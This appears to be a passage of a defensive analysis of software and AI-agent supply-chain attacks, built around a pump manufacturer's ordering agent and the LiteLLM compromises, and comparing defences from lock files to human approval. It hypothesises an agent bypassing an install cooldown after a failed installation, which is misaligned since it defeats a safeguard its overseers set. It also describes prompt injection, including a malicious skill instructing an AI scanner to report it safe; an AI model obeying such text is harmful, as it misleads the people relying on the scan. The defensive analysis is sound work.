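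The pump manufacturer would probably gain more from a few specific promises than from a longer questionnaire. Its contract could require the agent vendor to give notice before changing the model, adding an agent or moving to another gateway, and to report within a day if one of those suppliers is breached. The vendor would need similar promises from its own suppliers, and a large model provider may refuse to negotiate them.

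The last objection is that a detailed list could help attackers choose targets. For open-source packages, the added risk is probably modest. Attackers can already see which packages are popular, and those who compromised Trivy and LiteLLM did not need their victims' SBOMs. A vendor can also share its list privately.

The objection is stronger for AI-BOMs and for maps of goods suppliers. An agent's exact instructions could help an attacker write a working prompt injection, and a list of factories could reveal that every motor maker depends on one bearing plant. A vendor can limit the first risk by giving the buyer a hash of the instructions instead of the text. The buyer could then tell when the instructions had changed, and ask why, without holding a copy that someone might steal.

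## Limiting how far a failure spreads

The pump manufacturer will never know everything in its two chains, so it also needs defences that work without that knowledge. Different defences act when a component's maker publishes it, before anyone installs it, while the agent runs, or after something has gone wrong. The manufacturer controls only a few of them and depends on the agent vendor and the vendor's suppliers for the rest.

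### Pinned versions and waiting periods

The strictest form of pinning uses a lock file that records each package's exact version and hash, so that the package manager refuses any file whose hash differs. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, records versions without hashes, so it does not produce a lock file. PyPI also advises pipelines to call add-ons by the hash of a specific code change, because a tag can be moved to different code. A pipeline that did this would have kept running the genuine Trivy add-on in March.

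A lock file is only as safe as the version it names. If the agent vendor had updated its lock file while the malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI, the file would have pinned the malware. A waiting period, or cooldown, reduces this risk by making the package manager ignore releases younger than a set age.

PyPI gives three days as an example of how long to wait before installing a new release. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, from 10:39 to 13:11 UTC on 24 March. A machine with a three-day delay would not have accepted them until almost 70 hours after PyPI had quarantined them. A four-hour delay would also have been long enough to avoid them, as well as the malicious Telnyx versions, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes by PyPI's figure.

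Other attacks followed a similar pattern. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were removed within about 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. An earlier count by William Woodruff was less favourable, with eight of ten attacks having a window of opportunity of less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). Both counts include only discovered attacks, so they probably overstate the benefit of waiting.

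Waiting also depends on someone else finding the malware first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch's engineer noticed the malware only because it froze a laptop that had just installed it. If everybody waited three days, accidental discoveries like this would come three days later. Security companies can scan new uploads without waiting, and reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. But Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* points out that scanners recognise malware only when they have a rule for the signs it shows.

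The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that urgent fixes arrive late. LiteLLM (2026) warned in October that, with AI agents, a public fix can immediately show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade. It is setting up a private registry to distribute fixes for the most serious flaws before their public release. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update programs, skip the waiting period for security updates by default, but this helps only if somebody has identified the update as a security fix.

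Ordinary bug fixes are easier to miss. FutureSearch had a billing problem after it deployed an older version of LiteLLM, although the fix had been in the main code for three weeks. Its staff had got into the habit of staying a release or two behind, partly because of the March attack.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, or about 9%, had adopted a waiting period in the ten months to April. The usual delay was seven days. One project had typed "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4", so the setting did not delay any updates.

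A delay in Dependabot covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs its own install command would bypass it, so PyPI recommends setting the delay for the whole machine. Even then, one extra option in the install command turns the delay off, and an agent trying to get past a failed installation might add that option. A private mirror, which is a company's own copy of the registry with only approved versions, would be harder to bypass if the agent's machine cannot reach the public registry.

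Lock files can also cover agent skills. Bhardwaj's program SkillFortify locks skills to fixed versions and checks before installation whether their code could do more than they declare. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms, and its F1 score of 96.15% implies that it caught 250 of the malicious ones. Tracing the flow of data through a skill caught nothing in Bhardwaj's tests that simple pattern matching had missed. A lock file can't prevent changes in the behaviour of a tool that runs on someone else's server.

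### Short-lived credentials and attestations

Package maintainers can make a stolen publishing token less useful by using short-lived tokens instead of permanent ones. PyPI's Trusted Publishing, like npm's, gives a project's release pipeline a credential that expires soon after it is issued, so someone who finds it in a log a month later can't use it.

The same system can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which pipeline built a release and from which source. The pipeline proves its identity to a signing service, receives a short-lived certificate naming its repository and workflow, and then signs a statement that includes the release's hash. A buyer's software can check that the file has not changed since the statement was signed and that the expected pipeline signed it. An attestation doesn't show that the code is harmless, or that the people who started the pipeline were who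 they appeared to be.

Trusted publishing removes the token that the attackers used in March. LiteLLM adopted it after that attack, but in October an attacker with the organisation owner's token got the genuine pipeline to build, sign and publish malware. A buyer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, had claimed after the March attack that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" (*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*).

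An attestation that recorded where the code came from might have exposed the attacker's switch to a malicious repository, but only to a buyer who compared it with earlier releases.

Checks of this kind also miss many simpler attacks. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but that the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of those. They could not have evaded the rule with the other two. The study excluded attackers who control the pipeline, so it did not test an attack like the one in October.

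The rule also blocked harmless software. It refused the latest version of 1.6% of the most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Of the 16 failures among popular packages, 14 were caused by a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the package semver. A stricter check that raised an alert at any change in the full signing identity flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the certificates name the branch or version tag, which can change between releases.

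### Permissions, network limits and spending limits

An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. The ordering agent needs to read stock levels and place orders below $10,000 with approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change their bank details. If the purchasing system enforces these limits, they still hold when an attacker controls the agent, whereas limits written only in the agent's instructions would not.

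Each agent should also have its own credentials. Suppose the vendor serves 300 manufacturers and keeps all their purchasing tokens on one machine. An attacker who broke into that machine could place orders as any of the 300. If the vendor split the tokens evenly among ten separately protected machines, one break-in would expose 30 customers.

The two attacks on LiteLLM show how a single powerful credential can defeat this separation. After the first attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. That isolation would have kept the March scanner away from the publishing token, but the owner's token stolen in October gave access to every repository.

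Network limits can stop malware from sending out what it steals. If the freight calculator only needs to contact one service for fuel prices, the vendor could block every other address. But someone has to write a correct list of allowed addresses for each tool, and malware can still misuse a service on the list.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, tried to recognise malicious traffic without such a list. They took real MCP servers and added hidden attacks to their tools, leaving the tools' descriptions and answers unchanged. Their system decrypts a tool's network traffic, turns it into a list of events, and has a small language model classify the list. The December version of the paper reports these results on 19,961 test cases from 109 servers, about 95% of them malicious:

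| Method | F1 score (1 is perfect) | Harmless tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners that read tool descriptions | 0.028 or less | 0–4.5% |
| General AI models reading network traffic | 0.838–0.908 | 26.5–34.4% |
| ShieldNet | 0.998 | 2.2% |

The paper's other figures imply that ShieldNet caught about 99.6% of the malicious tools. For single uses of a tool, its F1 score was 0.995 and its false-alarm rate was 0.8%. It scored 0.949 to 0.982 on three kinds of attack missing from its training data.

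Malicious tools are much rarer in practice than in this test. If 10 of 10,000 tools were malicious, ShieldNet would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 220, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Staff could investigate 230 tools once, but not every day. ShieldNet also made a normal session about 21% longer.

The researchers tested ShieldNet on attacks they wrote themselves, each of which ran every time the agent used the tool. The tests excluded malware that waits before acting, tools on remote servers, and purely local damage such as deleting files. ShieldNet would also miss a wrong order, because the traffic would look normal. Because ShieldNet decrypts traffic, anyone who broke into it could read the passwords and keys passing through it.

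Spending limits work like caps on order size. *Run a LiteLLM Proxy on Kubernetes as the LLM Gateway* (DevToCash, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each agent a "virtual key" with a list of permitted models, a rate limit and a monthly budget. When the budget runs out, the agent gets an error. The company can switch off one agent without affecting the others, and a thief can do much less with a stolen virtual key than with a model provider's real key, but the gateway still holds the real keys. The guide explains how to set this up but does not measure how much loss it prevents.

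A budget can also reveal a fault that produces no errors. According to LiteLLM, a bug in its software in July raised some customers' daily spending two- to threefold while every answer remained correct. If a company had set its monthly budget at one and a half times normal spending and costs tripled on the first of the month, the budget would last 15 days. A daily budget with the same margin would run out after half a day of steady use. In both cases the agent would then stop working, although its answers had been correct.

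Limits on the cost of running a model do not limit what an agent buys. An agent can order $9,000 of unwanted steel using a few cents' worth of tokens, so the purchasing system needs separate limits on daily and weekly orders.

### Human approval

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying into a new bank account, deleting a database or publishing a release. There is little direct evidence on how well people check agents' work when they have many requests to approve. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in multi-agent systems, but they do not measure it.

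C.H. Robinson's two freight agents can make 100 decisions at once. If each check took two minutes, one person would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check them all, and many of the trucks would have left by then.

A reviewer may catch more mistakes by checking fewer requests. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day and five are wrong. A hurried reviewer who checks all 500 and notices 40% of the errors catches two a day on average. Now suppose the system sends the reviewer only the 50 riskiest requests, which include four of the errors. If the extra time per request lets the reviewer notice 80% of those errors, the average rises to 3.2, though the fifth error goes through without review. This works only if the system can tell which requests are risky.

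People under pressure to work faster may also relax the approval rule, as LiteLLM did in the week of the October attack. The attacker could have used the owner's stolen token to remove the stricter rule anyway, so the rule would have been safer in a system that this token could not change. Similarly, the pump manufacturer's purchasing system should not let the agent's account raise its own $10,000 limit.

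### Why cancelled credentials keep working

After a theft, the victim has to quickly cancel every credential the thief may hold. In October, thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials within hours, so a company that removed LiteLLM's malicious release immediately but waited until the next morning to cancel its keys would have been too late.

Companies often fail to finish the job, as Trivy's team, Checkmarx, Cline and LiteLLM all did.

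Three weaknesses recur in these cases. First, credentials accumulate in caches, configuration files and old projects, and no single list shows them all. Second, staff tend to check that they did the task instead of checking whether it worked. Cline's staff relied on a management page, but trying the exposed token would have shown at once that it still worked. Third, a missed credential causes no visible problem until someone misuses it, while cancelling the wrong one can stop a working service immediately.

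A company with many credentials to cancel will probably miss at least one. If it has 100 and has a 99% chance of cancelling each one correctly, independently of the others, its chance of cancelling them all correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Credentials that expire automatically help because a forgotten one soon stops working.

In October, according to Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM cancelled every token for every internal system, including systems it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. It also removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe. These steps were disruptive, but they did not require an accurate list of what the attacker had taken. A company should also shut the intruder out before it issues new credentials, because otherwise the intruder may copy those too, as could have happened at Trivy.

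The people who can act also have to be reachable. LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to remove the malicious server images than to remove the PyPI release, partly because it was early morning in California and staff had to wake the colleagues with access.

### Rolling back, staged releases and halts

The simplest remedy for a faulty new version is to restore the previous one, if someone has kept it and it still works with everything else. But rolling back does not recover stolen keys or cancel orders. If the ordering agent ran a faulty version from Monday to Wednesday, the vendor could restore Friday's version in minutes, but the manufacturer would still have to find three days of orders, phone the suppliers, and remove any false notes the agent had saved.

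Staged releases limit the number of customers a bad update reaches. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty 2024 file to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than 8 million, and the company would have noticed the problem almost at once. Staged releases work less well for faults that appear slowly or rarely. Malware that quietly copies keys can pass through every stage, and a bad ordering rule may look fine until the goods arrive.

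In September, LiteLLM's gateway had a rare fault that made it use more and more memory, but only when a model provider kept failing and an internal database was unreachable at the same time. A small trial group would probably never have met both conditions. The company had a fix on 3 September and put it in a test release of the next version, but two days later it declared the older version stable without the fix. One customer's servers then crashed dozens of times and returned thousands of errors before the company released a corrected version on 9 September.

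An automatic halt stops an agent when something passes a limit, such as twice the usual number of orders in a day. It acts faster than a person and works even if nobody knows the cause. But every rule produces some false stops. If each rule wrongly stops the agent on 1% of 250 working days, 20 independent rules would cause about 50 false stops a year. Staff might then restart the agent without looking for the cause.

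Halting a system can also make a small failure worse. In April, when a database behind some LiteLLM gateways stopped responding, the gateways typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. The frozen gateways failed an automatic health check, which shut them down. Customers lost the whole gateway because of a brief database fault that should not have stopped it.

A halted agent should alert someone, not send an order for zero, which a supplier could mistake for a fall in demand. People then need a way to carry on by hand, as Maersk's staff did after NotPetya. The pump manufacturer could keep a daily copy of its open orders and suppliers' phone numbers somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent, its cloud platform or email. If the agent normally sends 200 orders a day and two buyers can handle 40 each, 120 orders will wait. The manufacturer therefore has to decide beforehand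 what to order first, based on which shortages would stop the factory soonest.

### AI agents that guard the supply chain

Companies can also use AI agents to look for attacks. In the October case, jobs that stole secrets ran in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the malicious release, according to *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026), a report for the security company Socket. An alert that day might have prevented the release, but nobody has shown that an AI agent would have raised one.

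*Agentic AI for Autonomous Defense in Software Supply Chain Security* (Syed, Belgaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that inspects code changes, packages, permissions and pipeline records. It can block a build, isolate a package or ask a person to review the issue. The researchers trained it on 50,000 simulated pipeline runs, rewarding it for stopping attacks and penalising false alarms and delays. They then tested it on real pipelines, using open-source projects with known flaws.

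In the reported tests, detection was better and responses were faster than with a system of fixed rules, and build time increased by less than 6% on average. The tests covered coding and configuration flaws, such as missing access controls, but not an attacker who used an owner's stolen token to start a normal-looking release. The results therefore provide little evidence about the October attack.

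A guard agent needs broad access, which makes it another dependency to protect. The agents that Syed and colleagues describe can cancel credentials and pause builds, so an attacker who controlled them could do the same. The March attackers reached LiteLLM by using the access of another security tool, Trivy. Defences can also leak secrets by accident. In March, LiteLLM reported that some customers' safety filters had caused the gateway to copy API keys into its logs, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

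An AI scanner can also be manipulated by the text it is checking. For example, a malicious skill might contain an instruction to report it as safe. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that, for this reason, treats everything it examines as untrusted. A cautious company could let a guard agent read records and raise alarms, but limit its independent actions to ones that staff can easily reverse, such as pausing a release.

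### The defences compared

The ratings in the last column reflect how directly anyone has tested each defence against realistic failures.

| Defence | Failure it stops | Failure it misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Automatic installation of a new malicious release; altered files | Malware in the pinned version; tools on remote servers | Regular updating; old flaws remain | Good: protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March |
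| Waiting period | Malware that others find within days | Slow-burning backdoors; flaws in older versions | Late fixes, unless someone makes an exception | Good for stolen-credential attacks: one day would have kept out 36 of 41 releases |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Later use of a stolen token | An attacker inside the pipeline | Changes to the release process | Moderate: removes the March route, but October shows the limit |
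| Attestation checks | Some releases that bypass the usual pipeline | Malware that the genuine pipeline builds | Blocked updates and false alerts | Moderate, and unfavourable: 17 of 41 flagged, 15 of them avoidable |
| Narrow permissions and separate credentials | Spread from one agent or customer to others | Harm within the permitted actions; theft of a master credential | Set-up work; more credentials to manage | Moderate: several incidents, no controlled test |
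| Network limits and monitoring | Theft of data through unusual connections | Local damage, remote tools and wrong orders | Rules to maintain, slower tools and false alarms | Moderate: strong laboratory results on researchers' own attacks |
| Spending and order limits | Runaway costs and very large orders | Many small losses below the limit | Blocked legitimate work | Moderate for order caps, from simulations; weak for model budgets |
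| Human approval | Obvious mistakes in irreversible actions | Plausible errors; approval with a stolen token | Staff time and delay | Weak: little measurement at high volume |
| Cancelling credentials | Further use of stolen access | Forgotten credentials; data already taken | Interrupted services | Good that incomplete cancellation causes harm, from repeated incidents |
| Rolling back | Continued running of a faulty version | Stolen data and orders already sent | Keeping and testing old versions | Moderate: incident reports |
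| Staged release | A visible fault reaching every customer | Quiet theft, rare faults and slow errors | Slower updates | Moderate: CrowdStrike's failure without it |
| Automatic halt | Fast, measurable runaway behaviour | Errors that stay within normal limits | False stops, which can cause outages | Weak: few tests, and cases of harm |
| Manual fallback | A complete stop when systems fail | Work beyond what staff can handle | Training, spare staff and current records | Moderate: Maersk's ten days |
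| Defensive AI agents | Known kinds of flaw and suspicious changes | New attacks, and text that misleads the agent | Computing time and another powerful dependency | Weak: mostly developers' own tests |
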